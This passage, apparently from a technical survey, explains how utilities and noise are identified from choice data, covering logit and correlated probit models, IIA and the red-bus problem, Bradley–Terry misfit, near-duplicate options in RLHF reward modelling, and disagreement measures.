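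Both Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, and Chen and Liu remove this freedom by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. A lottery with a 30% chance of the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, then has an expected utility of 0.3. Suppose a person chooses a sure middle outcome over this lottery 82% of the time, and over a lottery with a 60% chance of the best outcome 50% of the time. If the middle outcome has utility $u$, then

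$$\alpha(u - 0.3) = \log\frac{0.82}{0.18} \approx 1.5, \qquad \alpha(u - 0.6) = \log\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0.$$

The second equation gives $u = 0.6$, and the first then gives $\alpha = 5$.

Fixing the two endpoints is still a convention. Chen and Liu point out that one could instead fix the size of the noise at 1 and let the utility of the best outcome vary. In this example, the utilities would then be 0, 3 and 5, and the predictions would be the same. The advantage of fixing the endpoints is that sensitivity then equals the log-odds of choosing the best outcome over the worst.

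This meaning depends on which outcomes are in the set. If the observer adds a new best outcome twice as good as the old one, the middle outcome falls to 0.3 and the sensitivity rises to 10, although the person hasn't changed. In a related criticism, the economist Nathaniel Wilcox argued in 2011 that sensitivity estimates are not comparable across contexts unless the utility scale is reset for each one. Helzner accepts the point. When applying the model to choices by the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Helzner draws conclusions about sensitivity only from comparisons within one set of decisions.

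### How many different lotteries an observer needs

With $K$ outcomes and two of their utilities fixed, the unknowns are the other $K-2$ utilities and the sensitivity. Helzner proves that choice probabilities determine all of them if the sensitivity is above zero, the differences between the lotteries span $K-1$ independent directions, and the comparisons link the lotteries into one connected network. The condition on the differences is the same rank condition as for weights, with outcome probabilities as the features.

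In the example, $K = 3$. The 30% offer changes the probabilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes by (−0.7, 1, −0.3), and the 60% offer changes them by (−0.4, 1, −0.6). These changes are linearly independent, so two offers are enough. A choice between a 50% chance of the middle outcome and a 15% chance of the best would not have worked as the second offer, because it changes the probabilities by (−0.35, 0.5, −0.15), which is half the changes from the 30% offer.

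The redundant offer is still useful as a test. It halves the utility difference, so the person should take the chance of the middle outcome 68% of the time. A very different frequency would mean that the person doesn't maximise expected utility with logit noise. The Allais paradox, a pattern of choices between lotteries that violates expected utility, suggests that this is common.

An observer with too few offers may be misled even if the sensitivity is known. Suppose money runs from 0 to 1, utility is $x^r$, and a smaller $r$ means more aversion to risk. A person with a sensitivity of 50 chooses between 0.5 for certain and a coin flip between 0.2 and 0.8. They take the certain amount 71% of the time if $r = 0.8$, 86% if $r = 0.5$, and 71% again if $r = 0.1$. At $r = 0.1$, the utility curve is so flat between 0.2 and 0.8 that the two options have almost the same utility. Helzner cites a 2018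 result by Apesteguia and Ballester about such reversals. Adding an offer that includes an endpoint of the money range solves the problem. Between 0.5 for certain and a 90% chance of 1, a person with $r = 0.8$ almost never takes the certain amount, while a person with $r = 0.1$ takes it 84% of the time.

Chen and Liu let a person's utility of money be any increasing, concave function with a bounded slope, rather than a formula such as $x^r$, and estimate it together with the size of the noise. They show that if the lotteries involve $N$ different amounts of money, the estimated utilities of those amounts are unique when the offers have rank $N-1$ and the estimated noise is finite.

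Between these amounts, choices only put bounds on the utility. If the utilities of 0, 50 and 100 dollars are 0, 0.6 and 1, concavity implies that the utility of 25 dollars is at least 0.3, because the curve can't fall below the straight line from 0 to 50. It is at most 0.4, because the curve can't be steeper from 50 to 100 than from 25 to 50. Adding a lottery that pays 25 dollars would narrow this range, but repeating the same lotteries would not.

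### How much noise is useful

Some noise helps, but too much or too little makes utility hard to estimate from a fixed offer. The table again uses the choice between the sure middle outcome, with utility 0.6, and a 30% chance of the best outcome. In this example, the observer knows the person's sensitivity and estimates only the utility.

| Sensitivity | Chooses the sure outcome | Standard error of its utility after 1,000 choices |
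|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 0.064 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.016 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.032 |
| 50 | over 99.9999% | 1.1 |

At a sensitivity of 1, choices are close to random. At 50, the person would probably make the same choice all 1,000 times, and the observer would learn only that the utility is above 0.3. Chen and Liu's bound on the estimation error also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest sensitivity they allow, although the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of choices. If some utility function explains every observed choice, the estimated noise shrinks to the smallest value the analyst allows.

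A very consistent person is hard to learn about only when the offers are fixed. If the observer can adjust the chance of the best outcome after each answer, ten questions are enough to locate the person's point of indifference to within 0.001. Noise in the choices therefore partly substitutes for variety in the offers.

### Decisions under uncertainty

Uncertainty about outcomes can supply this variety even when the observer doesn't choose the questions. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell study someone who makes a series of yes-or-no decisions without errors but doesn't know all the facts, such as an emergency-room doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the loss from treating a patient who isn't having one, and $1-c$ the loss from failing to treat a patient who is. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$,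 treating has an expected loss of $(1-q)c$ and not treating has an expected loss of $q(1-c)$, so the doctor should treat when $q \geq c$.

If the doctor treats a patient with a 22% chance of a heart attack but not one with an 18% chance, $c$ must lie between 0.18 and 0.22. If the tests always settled the diagnosis, the doctor would treat everyone having a heart attack and nobody else, whatever the value of $c$. Laidlaw and Russell prove that decisions made without uncertainty can't identify the trade-off at all. Their other examples of decisions under uncertainty are whether to quarantine a traveller who has symptoms but no test result, and whether to convict someone on circumstantial evidence. Nobody would quarantine a traveller known to be healthy, so that decision doesn't show how someone weighs public health against freedom of movement.

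Estimating $c$ to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/(p_c\varepsilon)$ decisions, where $p_c$ is the density of cases close to the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 takes on the order of a hundred decisions, or a thousand if cases near the threshold are ten times rarer. Because every decision is on the correct side of the threshold, halving the error only doubles the number of decisions needed, whereas it quadruples the number needed with logit frequencies. A single slip would make this simple method fail, since no threshold would then fit all the decisions, and the observer would need a noise model again.

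The method also requires the observer to know the probability the doctor acted on. If the observer believes the doctor saw a 40% risk when the doctor saw 20%, the observer will infer a loss twice the true one. Laidlaw and Russell extend the method to some doctors who ignore part of the evidence, under assumptions about which rules those doctors might be using.

Helzner examines the harder case in which the observer must estimate beliefs as well as utilities. A 50% chance of something with utility 0.6 is worth as much as a 60% chance of something with utility 0.5, so a difference in beliefs can offset a difference in utilities. Adding lotteries with stated probabilities identifies the utilities in principle. In simulations with three outcomes, however, replacing 25 of 50 uncertain choices with lottery choices narrowed the interval for the utilities by only about 0.8% and left the average error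 essentially unchanged.

This is less surprising given how noisy the simulated people's choices were. Their median sensitivity was 1, as in the first row of the table, and 25 choices like the one in that row would leave a standard error of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Helzner also didn't design the lotteries to be informative, and suggests comparing the middle outcome with an even gamble between the best and the worst.

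### Learning from players who don't always take the best option

Imperfect choices can also reveal how a person ranks the options below the best one. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) considers a moderator, such as a route-guidance service, that recommends actions to several players and sees whether they follow the advice. The moderator controls how the recommendations are drawn, and therefore what each player believes about the others.

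Suppose the service recommends route A to a driver. Route B would be 2 minutes faster than A if the bridge is clear but 3 minutes slower if it is jammed, so the driver is indifferent between A and B when the chance of a jam is 40%. If a third route is better than both at that point, a driver who always takes the best route never reveals this threshold. But if the driver takes every route that is better than the recommended one at least some of the time, B appears among their choices when the chance of a jam is below 40% and disappears above it. The moderator therefore learns the 2-to-3 ratio of time saved to time lost.

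Alanqary and colleagues prove that feedback of this second kind identifies each player's utilities, apart from scale and shifts that don't affect the player's decisions. The result holds for typical games in which no action is weakly dominated (never better than some alternative and sometimes worse). Feedback from players who always choose the best action can leave a larger set of possible utilities.

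Their model of imperfect choice is unusual because players never deviate to an action that would make them worse off. The moderator uses only which actions can occur, not how often they do. In the ordinary logit model every action can occur, so knowing which actions are possible would reveal nothing about utility. The result therefore supports learning from second-best choices, but it doesn't show that the moderator could learn from ordinary mistakes without knowing how often they occur.

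### When the logit form is wrong

An observer with enough lottery data can check the shape of the noise directly. In the worked example, the logit model predicts that the person takes the sure outcome 95% of the time when the alternative has no chance of the best outcome, 92% when the chance is 10%, and 82% when it is 30%. If the person takes the sure outcome 99.9% of the time when the alternative has no chance of the best outcome, the logit form is wrong, assuming the person maximises expected utility.

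Comparisons without lotteries allow a different check, because in the Bradley–Terry model odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B by 4 to 1 and B to C by 4 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) state the general condition that comparisons fit the model if and only if we can assign each option a positive number such that the odds between any two options equal the ratio of their numbers.

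They also show that the condition holds whenever the winner and the loser of each comparison are drawn independently, given the context. An option's score is then the logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. For example, an answer that makes up 6% of winners and 2% of losers has a score of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. Developers of language models can produce such data by taking winners from one source and losers from another. The Bradley–Terry model will then fit perfectly even if nobody compared the answers, so a good fit doesn't show that the scores measure anyone's utility. But if each winning answer is an edited version of the losing one, winners and losers are closely dependent, and Pukdee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may be wrong.

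When the condition fails, fitting the model with unlimited data still produces definite scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, averaged over pairs. Pairs that are compared more often get more weight in this average, so the scores depend on who was asked to compare what.

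Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 80% of the time. No Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce this, and the best fit changes with the mix of comparisons:

| How often A and C are compared | Fitted: A over B | Fitted: A over C | Score gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 94% | 2.8 |
| As often as each other pair | 73% | 87% | 1.9 |
| Ten times as often as each other pair | 68% | 81% | 1.5 |

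The preferences are the same in every row, but the inferred distance between A and C is nearly twice as large in the first row as in the last. The inferred order can even change if preferences form a cycle. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, but rarely compare C with A, the fit will rank A above C.

In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, more data brought the scores close to the same target whether or not the model was correct. But after 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were still off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct and 6.6 when it was wrong. If a model's scores have settled but its predictions for particular pairs remain consistently off, the model may be wrong. The observer can then use a more flexible model, or at least collect each kind of comparison as often as it will arise in the actual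 decisions.

### Margin and connectivity

Even with the correct model, some comparisons are much more useful than others. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to two quantities. The *margin* is the difference between two options' true scores. An estimate ranks the options correctly if its error is smaller than the margin, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is large. *Connectivity* measures how well the comparisons link the options on which the scores will be used. Their bound on the squared error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

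Suppose options fall into two groups and nobody compares an option in one group with an option in the other. Adding 10 to every score in one group does not change any prediction, so the distance between the groups is unidentified. If 10 of 10,000 comparisons are between the groups, the distance is identified, but its standard error is at least 0.6 because the other 9,990 comparisons contain no information about it. When scores are weighted sums of features, connectivity is measured by the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is zero when the rank condition fails and small when the condition barely holds.

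Pukdee and colleagues also trained four reward models, which score a language model's answers, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four on comparisons from UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, with 82% accuracy. The model trained on SHP, which had the highest connectivity to the test comparisons but the smallest margins, reached 78%. The two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had large margins but low connectivity, and their models reached 74% and 75%. The pattern fits the theory, but there were only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF despite its lower connectivity. The test labels also came from another reward model rather than from people.

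### When the shape of the noise is unknown

An observer can avoid choosing between logit and probit by assuming only that the noise favours neither option. More exactly, the median of the noise difference must be zero for every offer. The person then accepts an offer more than half the time if it raises their utility and less than half the time if it lowers it. Charles Manski built the *maximum score estimator* on this idea in 1975. With $s_j = 1$ for an accepted offer and $s_j = -1$ for a refused one, it picks the weights that maximise

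$$\sum_j s_j \,\mathrm{sign}(w \cdot \Delta x_j),$$

which amounts to predicting as many choices as possible correctly.

Someone with weights (3, 2) on income and free time is less than 50% likely to accept an offer that takes away more than 1.5 units of free time per unit of income. The observer can find this crossing point without knowing the shape of the noise. It gives the ratio of the weights but not their overall size, because (6, 4) has the same crossing point. The offers must also vary finely. If they take away only 1 or 2 units of free time per unit of income, the observer learns only that the ratio lies between 1 and 2.

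In the lottery example, the middle outcome's utility of 0.6 doesn't depend on the logit formula, because it comes from the offer that the person accepts half the time, but the sensitivity of 5 does. Lotteries can thus recover distances between utilities when the shape of the noise is unknown. The method also works when the noise is larger for some offers than for others.

The drawback of the maximum score estimator is that it converges slowly. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. In 1992, Joel Horowitz proposed a smoothed version that replaces the sign function's abrupt jump with a gradual transition. This allows ordinary standard errors to be used under additional smoothness conditions.

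The zero-median assumption can be false. Suppose the person with weights (3, 2) is reluctant to change anything and treats every change as a loss of 0.6. They will give up at most 1.2 units of free time for a unit of income, so the observer infers a ratio of 1.2. Offering the reverse trades would expose the error, because the person would give up a unit of income only for at least 1.8 units of free time. If the reluctance is equally strong in both directions, the correct ratio is 1.5, halfway between 1.2 and 1.8.

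## Options whose utilities are correlated

Logit models and the simplest probit models draw the noise for each option independently, so they can't represent the correlation between utilities that arises when options share an unrecorded feature. For example, a commuter who can't stand crowds will rate every bus low, whatever its colour. An observer who ignores this correlation may predict every choice between two options correctly and still be wrong about choices among three.

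### Red bus, blue bus

With more than two options, the logit model gives option $j$ the probability

$$P_j = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_k e^{v_k}}.$$

Under the logit formula, the ratio of the probabilities of options $i$ and $j$ is $e^{v_i - v_j}$, which is the same in every set that contains both. Only the logit formula has this property, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), as defined in *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

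Gerard Debreu objected to this property in 1960, and economists usually illustrate his objection with buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Drivers have no reason to switch, so we expect 50% of commuters to drive and 25% to take each bus. But IIA keeps the ratio of drivers to red-bus passengers at one to one, and the two buses are equally good, so the logit model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option. That would require a third of the drivers to switch to a bus.

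Xu and colleagues argue that the same thing happens constantly with text, because almost any message has a near-synonym. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular guesses at someone's favourite pet, adding "feline" as an option shouldn't make anyone less likely to pick "dog".

### Why pairwise choices hide the correlation

The *correlated probit model* avoids IIA by drawing the utilities of all the options from a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Suppose the utilities of three options each have mean 0 and variance 1, those of options 1 and 2 have correlation $\rho$, and that of option 3 is independent of both. The difference between any two utilities is then normal with mean 0, so every pairwise choice is 50–50, whatever $\rho$ is.

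Option 3 is the best of the three when $X_3 - X_1$ and $X_3 - X_2$ are both positive. These differences have correlation $(1+\rho)/2$, and the standard formula for two correlated normal variables gives

$$P(\text{3 is best}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

| Correlation between options 1 and 2 | Any choice between two options | Share choosing option 3 from all three | Share choosing option 1 or 2 |
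|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50–50 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 50–50 | 43% | 57% |
| 0.99 | 50–50 | 48% | 52% |

As the correlation approaches 1, options 1 and 2 become interchangeable, like a red bus and a blue bus, and option 3's share of choices approaches half. An observer who knows the rest of the set-up can also use the formula to infer the correlation from option 3's share. A share of 43% implies a correlation of 0.8, and a thousand three-way choices would estimate that correlation with a standard error of about 0.09.

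The rest of the set-up matters because choices depend only on differences between utilities. If all three utilities were independent, with variances of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8, every difference would have the same distribution as in the row for 0.8, and people would make the same choices from every set. Choices can reveal how much each difference varies. In this example, the variance of the difference is 0.4 between options 1 and 2, and 2 between either of them and option 3.

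*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) removes this freedom by subtracting the average utility across options from each option's utility in every draw, so that the utilities sum to zero, and then rescaling so that the variances of the $n$ options sum to $n$. It also assumes that $\Sigma$ has rank $n-1$, which means that the utilities have no exact linear relationship other than summing to zero. Under this convention, three options with uncorrelated utilities of equal variance have correlations of −0.5 with each other after the average is subtracted. A negative correlation in a small set therefore doesn't by itself show that people who like one option dislike the other.

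Their first theorem is that, for three or more options, pairwise choices never determine the model. For every $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, infinitely many other pairs of means and covariances predict exactly the same pairwise probabilities. The reason is visible in the formula for a single pair,

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. Each pair reveals only a ratio. If two options have equal means, the ratio is zero whatever their covariance. If the means all differ, one can move them slightly and adjust the standard deviations to compensate.

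Suppose three options have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the difference in utility between any two has a standard deviation of 1. People prefer option 1 to option 2 69% of the time, option 2 to option 3 69% of the time, and option 1 to option 3 84% of the time. Now lower the mean of option 2 to 0.4 and change the standard deviations for these three pairs to 1.2, 0.8 and 1. The pairwise frequencies stay the same, but the share of people who choose option 3 from all three falls from 10% to 6%. So pairwise choices don't determine even the means, only their order.

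How much the pairwise choice probabilities leave undetermined depends on the mean utilities. With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and the model has $n-2$ more unknowns than pairs. For 50 options whose means all differ, there are 1,225 probabilities for 1,273 unknowns, which is nearly enough. If the means are all equal, every probability is 50% whatever the covariances are, so the pairwise choices provide no information about the covariances.

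### How three-way choices recover it

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues then prove that three-way data determine both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. They start from the frequency of each ranking of three options, which can be calculated from best-of-three and pairwise choices. For example, the share of people who rank the options 1, 2, 3 is the share who prefer 2 to 3 minus the share who choose 2 from all three.

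The proof is geometric. Three utilities that sum to zero have only two degrees of freedom, so we can draw them as a cloud of points in a plane. Each pair of options ties along a line through the origin, and the three lines cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The observer knows what fraction of the cloud lies in each slice and wants to infer the cloud's centre and shape.

We can stretch the plane so that the cloud is circular with variance 1 in every direction. This changes the angles between the lines but not the fraction of the cloud in each slice. The pairwise frequency for two options is $\Phi$ of the distance from the cloud's centre to their line, so it determines that distance. For given distances, the fraction of the cloud in a wedge on the far side of two lines from the centre increases with the wedge's angle, so the fraction determines the angle. In the example with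 equal means, the lines cross at the centre, so the fraction is the angle divided by 360 degrees. The wedge in which option 3 is best measures 120 degrees if the correlation is 0 and 154 degrees if it is 0.8.

The three lines crossed at equal angles before the stretching. Apart from rotation and overall size, only one way of stretching the plane produces the observed angles, and undoing it recovers the original means and covariances.

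With more than three options, the observer can do this for each set of three, but each set has its own unknown scale. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} both include options 1 and 2, so the variance of the difference between those two options' utilities must be the same in both sets. Setting the two values equal puts the sets on a common scale, and repeating this step puts all the options on that scale.

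More options per question help only if the model allows the options' utilities to be correlated. Xu and colleagues show this with a reward model trained on choices among answers from GPT-3.5, which tends to be concise, and GPT-4, which tends to be informative. When a large majority prefers informative answers and each question offers one answer of each kind, the standard logit method correctly scores GPT-4 higher. When each question offers one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the same method can score GPT-3.5 higher. If 70% of people prefer the informative style and choose at random among the three GPT-4 answers, each of these wins 23% of the time and the GPT-3.5 answer wins 30%. The logit model cannot represent similar answers splitting a vote, so it scores the concise answer highest. In this example, the majority would have to exceed 75% for the model to get the order right.

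### How many three-way choices an observer needs

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and estimates every mean and covariance to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. It learns from rankings of three options that it selects itself, and the number it needs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2\gamma^{24}}\,\log\frac{n}{\delta}\,\log^6\frac{n}{\gamma\varepsilon},$$

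where $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the probability of every ranking of every three options. The algorithm doesn't need to ask about every set of three. With 100 options there are 161,700 such sets, and fewer than 10,000 are enough.

They also prove that no method could do much better in terms of $n$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. If some pair of options appears together in fewer than about $\log(1/\delta)/(4\varepsilon^2)$ questions, then for any method there is a covariance matrix on which its error is at least $\varepsilon/4$ with probability at least $\delta$. If an observer with 100 options wants at most a 5% chance that some covariance is off by 0.0125 or more, every pair has to appear in about 300 questions. A three-way question covers three pairs, so this takes about half a million questions.

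The upper bound is far less useful as a guide to sample size because it contains the factor $\gamma^{-24}$. There are six rankings of three options, so $\gamma$ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least about $5 \times 10^{18}$. This makes the bound too large for planning a survey, but it does show that the required sample size grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

The condition that every ranking occurs is also hardest to satisfy when the correlation is strong. In the example with equal means, the rarest rankings are the two that put option 3 between options 1 and 2. Each has a probability of 17% if the correlation is 0, 7% if it is 0.8 and 1.6% if it is 0.99. If one option is so bad that nobody ranks it above the others, the condition fails, and some of that option's covariances may be impossible to estimate.

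The proof also depends on the normal distribution at every step. If people either love or hate sea urchin, the distribution of its utility has two peaks, and no normal distribution fits. An observer can check for this by predicting choices from sets of four options and comparing the predictions with what people do. Three-way questions also take more effort, because someone who judges a language model's answers has to read three instead of two and rank them all rather than just pick the best.

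### Large gains in simulations, small ones on real data

To test the theory, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues took six films for each user, gave a model the user's ranking of four of them, and had it predict which of the other two the user preferred. The ranking can help a model that accounts for correlations between the films' utilities, but not a single logit model for the whole population, because under that model one person's ranking of four films contains no information about the other two.

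In simulated data with zero means and strong correlations, the probit model was right 79% of the time when trained on three-way choices but only 50% when trained on pairwise choices, no better than chance or the logit model. With strong correlations and means that differed at random, both probit models reached 95% and the logit model 79%. This fits the count of unknowns, since pairwise choices give no information about the covariances when the means are equal but leave out comparatively little when they differ.

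The pairwise model also estimated correlations from data that had none, and its estimates could depend on the starting values used in training. If the observer fits the model several times from different starting values and gets equally good fits with different correlations, this is a practical sign that the data don't identify the correlations.

On real data, the probit models were little or no more accurate than the logit model. On the sushi data in which every user ranked every item, the three-way probit model was right 68% of the time and the logit model 66%. On the joke data, both were right 61% of the time. On the Netflix and MovieLens film data, the two were within about a percentage point of each other, and sometimes the logit model was slightly ahead. The extra flexibility of the pairwise probit model hurt its accuracy, which was lower than the logit model's in nearly every case.

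Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gain to strong differences in the means. Some films are more popular than others, and a model that uses only popularity already predicts many choices, so a clue about a person's taste adds little. Suppose the clue has a correlation of 0.2 with the difference between two utilities. If the two means are equal, the clue raises accuracy from 50% to 56%. If the means alone give 61% accuracy, the clue raises it only to 61.6%, because the clue is rarely strong enough to reverse the prediction.

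The correlations look sensible. They are 0.56 between *Spider-Man* and its sequel and −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. Small gains in accuracy on pairs don't show that the correlations are unimportant, because correlations matter least when there are only two options.

### Learning the correlation from features

A correlated probit model with 100 options has 5,150 parameters. *Mixed logit* can have far fewer when the observer knows the options' features. It assigns each person a weight on every feature, with weights that vary across the population, and adds independent logit noise. Two options with similar features then have correlated utilities, because a high weight on a shared feature raises both. With five features and normally distributed weights, the model has 20 parameters. McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that, given suitable features and a suitable distribution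 of weights, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes.

Suppose half of the commuters get 4 more units of utility from driving than from taking a bus, and the other half get 4 fewer. With one bus, 98% of the first half and 2% of the second half drive, or 50% of all commuters. Adding the blue bus reduces the shares in the two halves to 96% and 1%, but 49% of all commuters still drive. IIA therefore fails for the population even though it holds for each commuter.

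When options' features are known, pairwise choices can also show how tastes vary. Suppose people's weights on a feature are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the remaining noise in each comparison is normal with standard deviation 1. People then accept one more unit of the feature 76% of the time and two more units 81% of the time. If everyone had the same weight, a rate of 76% for one unit would imply 92% for two. This is consistent with the theorem about pairwise data, which concerns options whose covariances can take any value. However, the inference assumes that the remaining noise is the same size in both comparisons, and it can't reveal correlations that come from unrecorded features.

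The older *nested logit* model sorts options into groups. For example, a commuter first chooses between car and bus, then chooses a particular bus. IIA holds among the buses and between the groups, but not between the car and one particular bus. The analyst usually has to supply the groups. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a result that the number of statistical tests needed to recover the groups from data grows at least quadratically with the number of options.

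### Correcting for similar options

Another approach is to decide in advance which options are similar and adjust for it. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, developed such a correction for robots that learn from the paths people choose. Roboticists usually apply the logit formula to whole paths and call it the Boltzmann model. A room contains endless near-copies of most paths, so the red-bus problem is everywhere. Their model, LESS, divides each path's weight by a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is:

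$$P(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of path $\xi$ and $s$ is the similarity of two paths' features. If a car has similarity 1 to itself and 0 to the buses, and the buses have similarity 1 to each other, the formula divides the car's weight by 1 and each bus's weight by 2. This gives the expected 50%, 25% and 25%.

Bobu and colleagues tested the model on 77 people who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. When the right side had three similar paths, 41% went left, while the Boltzmann model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. This result clearly contradicts the Boltzmann prediction and is compatible with LESS. However, only 37 people saw the second version, so the standard error is about 8 percentage points and a partial correction would fit just as well.

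They also had 12 people guide a robot arm that carried a coffee mug, and inferred each person's preferences using several random samples of alternative paths. With one demonstration at a time, inferences from LESS were generally more consistent across samples than those from the Boltzmann model in two of the three tasks. With all 12 demonstrations pooled, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true preferences, so the experiment couldn't show which model was more accurate.

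Near-copies of an option can distort the results even when people compare only two options at a time. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, A wins 65% of its comparisons and B wins 55%. If two near-copies of C are then added, and every pair is still compared equally often, A's win rate falls to 62.5% and B's rises to 67.5%. The usual way of fitting a Bradley–Terry model (with a penalty on large scores) ranks options by their average win rate, so B overtakes A although nobody's preferences have changed.

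Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that this standard method is sensitive to near-copies, and they propose giving less weight to options that resemble others. Treating C and its copies as roughly one option ranks A first again. In a case study with answers to a single prompt, adding near-copies changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones. Language models supplied the preferences, so the case study tests the method's stability, not its match to human judgement.

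Both corrections use a measure of similarity that is not learned from the choices, whereas three-way data let the observer learn it. Procaccia and colleagues suggest using the distance between numerical representations of two texts, and assume that nearby texts have nearly equal utility for everyone. "Take both tablets" and "Take neither tablet" could be close by such a measure, although the difference would matter greatly to a patient. LESS has a similar weakness because it measures similarity using features the designer chose.

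### What goes wrong when an agent chooses a menu

An agent needs to know the correlations between options' utilities if it picks several options for people to choose from, because a second option adds value only for people who prefer it to the first. If the agent picks one option for everybody, it only has to find the one with the highest mean utility. Pairwise choices are enough for this, because in the probit model that option is chosen over each of the others more than half the time.

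Suppose a canteen can offer two of three dishes. Two are fish dishes, each with a mean utility of 1, and the third is a lentil curry with a mean utility of 0.8. All three utilities have a variance of 1. The utilities of the fish dishes have a correlation of 0.8, and the curry's utility is independent of both. A diner picks the better dish on the menu, so the value of a menu is the mean of the higher of the two utilities.

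| Menu | Value if the agent assumes independence | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Both fish dishes | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| One fish dish and the curry | 1.47 | 1.47 |

The agent that assumes independence offers two fish dishes and loses 0.22 units per diner. Its model exactly matches every pairwise frequency, with 50% choosing one fish dish over the other and 56% choosing either over the curry, so more pairwise data would not correct the mistake. Data on choices among all three dishes would correct it, because more people would choose the curry than the model predicts.

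Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found the same pattern in the sushi data. For a menu with one item, all their random utility models picked toro (fatty tuna). For two items, the logit model picked toro and maguro (tuna), which tend to appeal to the same people. The three-way probit model picked maguro and uni (sea urchin), a divisive item whose utility is negatively correlated with that of both kinds of tuna. With menus of two or three items, more people in the test data found their favourite on the probit model's menu than on the logit model's. This measure doesn't account for how much people minded missing their favourite.

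The value of a varied menu also depends on what the noise represents. The canteen calculation treats the random part of utility as real enjoyment, which is reasonable if the randomness reflects differences in taste. If diners have the same tastes but misjudge the dishes, the curry adds no enjoyment, and the canteen would do better to serve only fish. Choices from menus look the same in both cases, although repeated answers from one person can help distinguish them.

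## Repeated choices and disagreement between people

Suppose a million people each choose once between A and B, and nobody records who gave which answer. In a *random* population, nobody has a lasting preference and everyone effectively tosses a coin. In a *split* population, half the people always choose A and the other half always choose B. Both populations produce about half As and half Bs, so an agent can't tell them apart from such answers, however many it collects. The difference still matters to the agent, because it can give everyone in the random population the cheaper option, but in the split population it should find out who wants which.

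Asking everyone the same question twice distinguishes the two populations, because half the people in the random population change their answer and nobody in the split population does.

### What disagreement can mean

The workshop paper *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a third possibility, which is that some people have no preference to report because they find the options equally good, can't compare them or would rather not say. If the form has only two buttons, they still have to press one, and the paper assumes that they are equally likely to press either.

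A choice of A counts as +1, a choice of B as −1 and "neither" as 0. Let $m$ be one person's average answer if they answered the same question many times. The *average preference* $\mu$ is the mean of $m$ across people. The *persistent disagreement* $\tau$ is the variance of $m$ across people, so it excludes noise within a person. The *non-binary share* $\alpha$ is the fraction of answers that would be "neither" if the form allowed it.

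| Population | $\mu$ | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Two people disagree | One person's two answers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Half always choose A, half always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference to report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$, but they only put limits on the other two quantities:

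$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

Saravanan and colleagues prove that these limits are exact, so every combination within them describes some population that fits the data. If 73% of people accept a trade of free time for income, $\mu$ is 0.46. Everyone might accept 73% of the time, which makes $\tau$ zero, or 73% might always accept and 27% always refuse, which makes $\tau$ 0.79. It could also be that 46% always accept and the other 54% have no preference and accept half the time.

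### Asking twice, and letting people decline to choose

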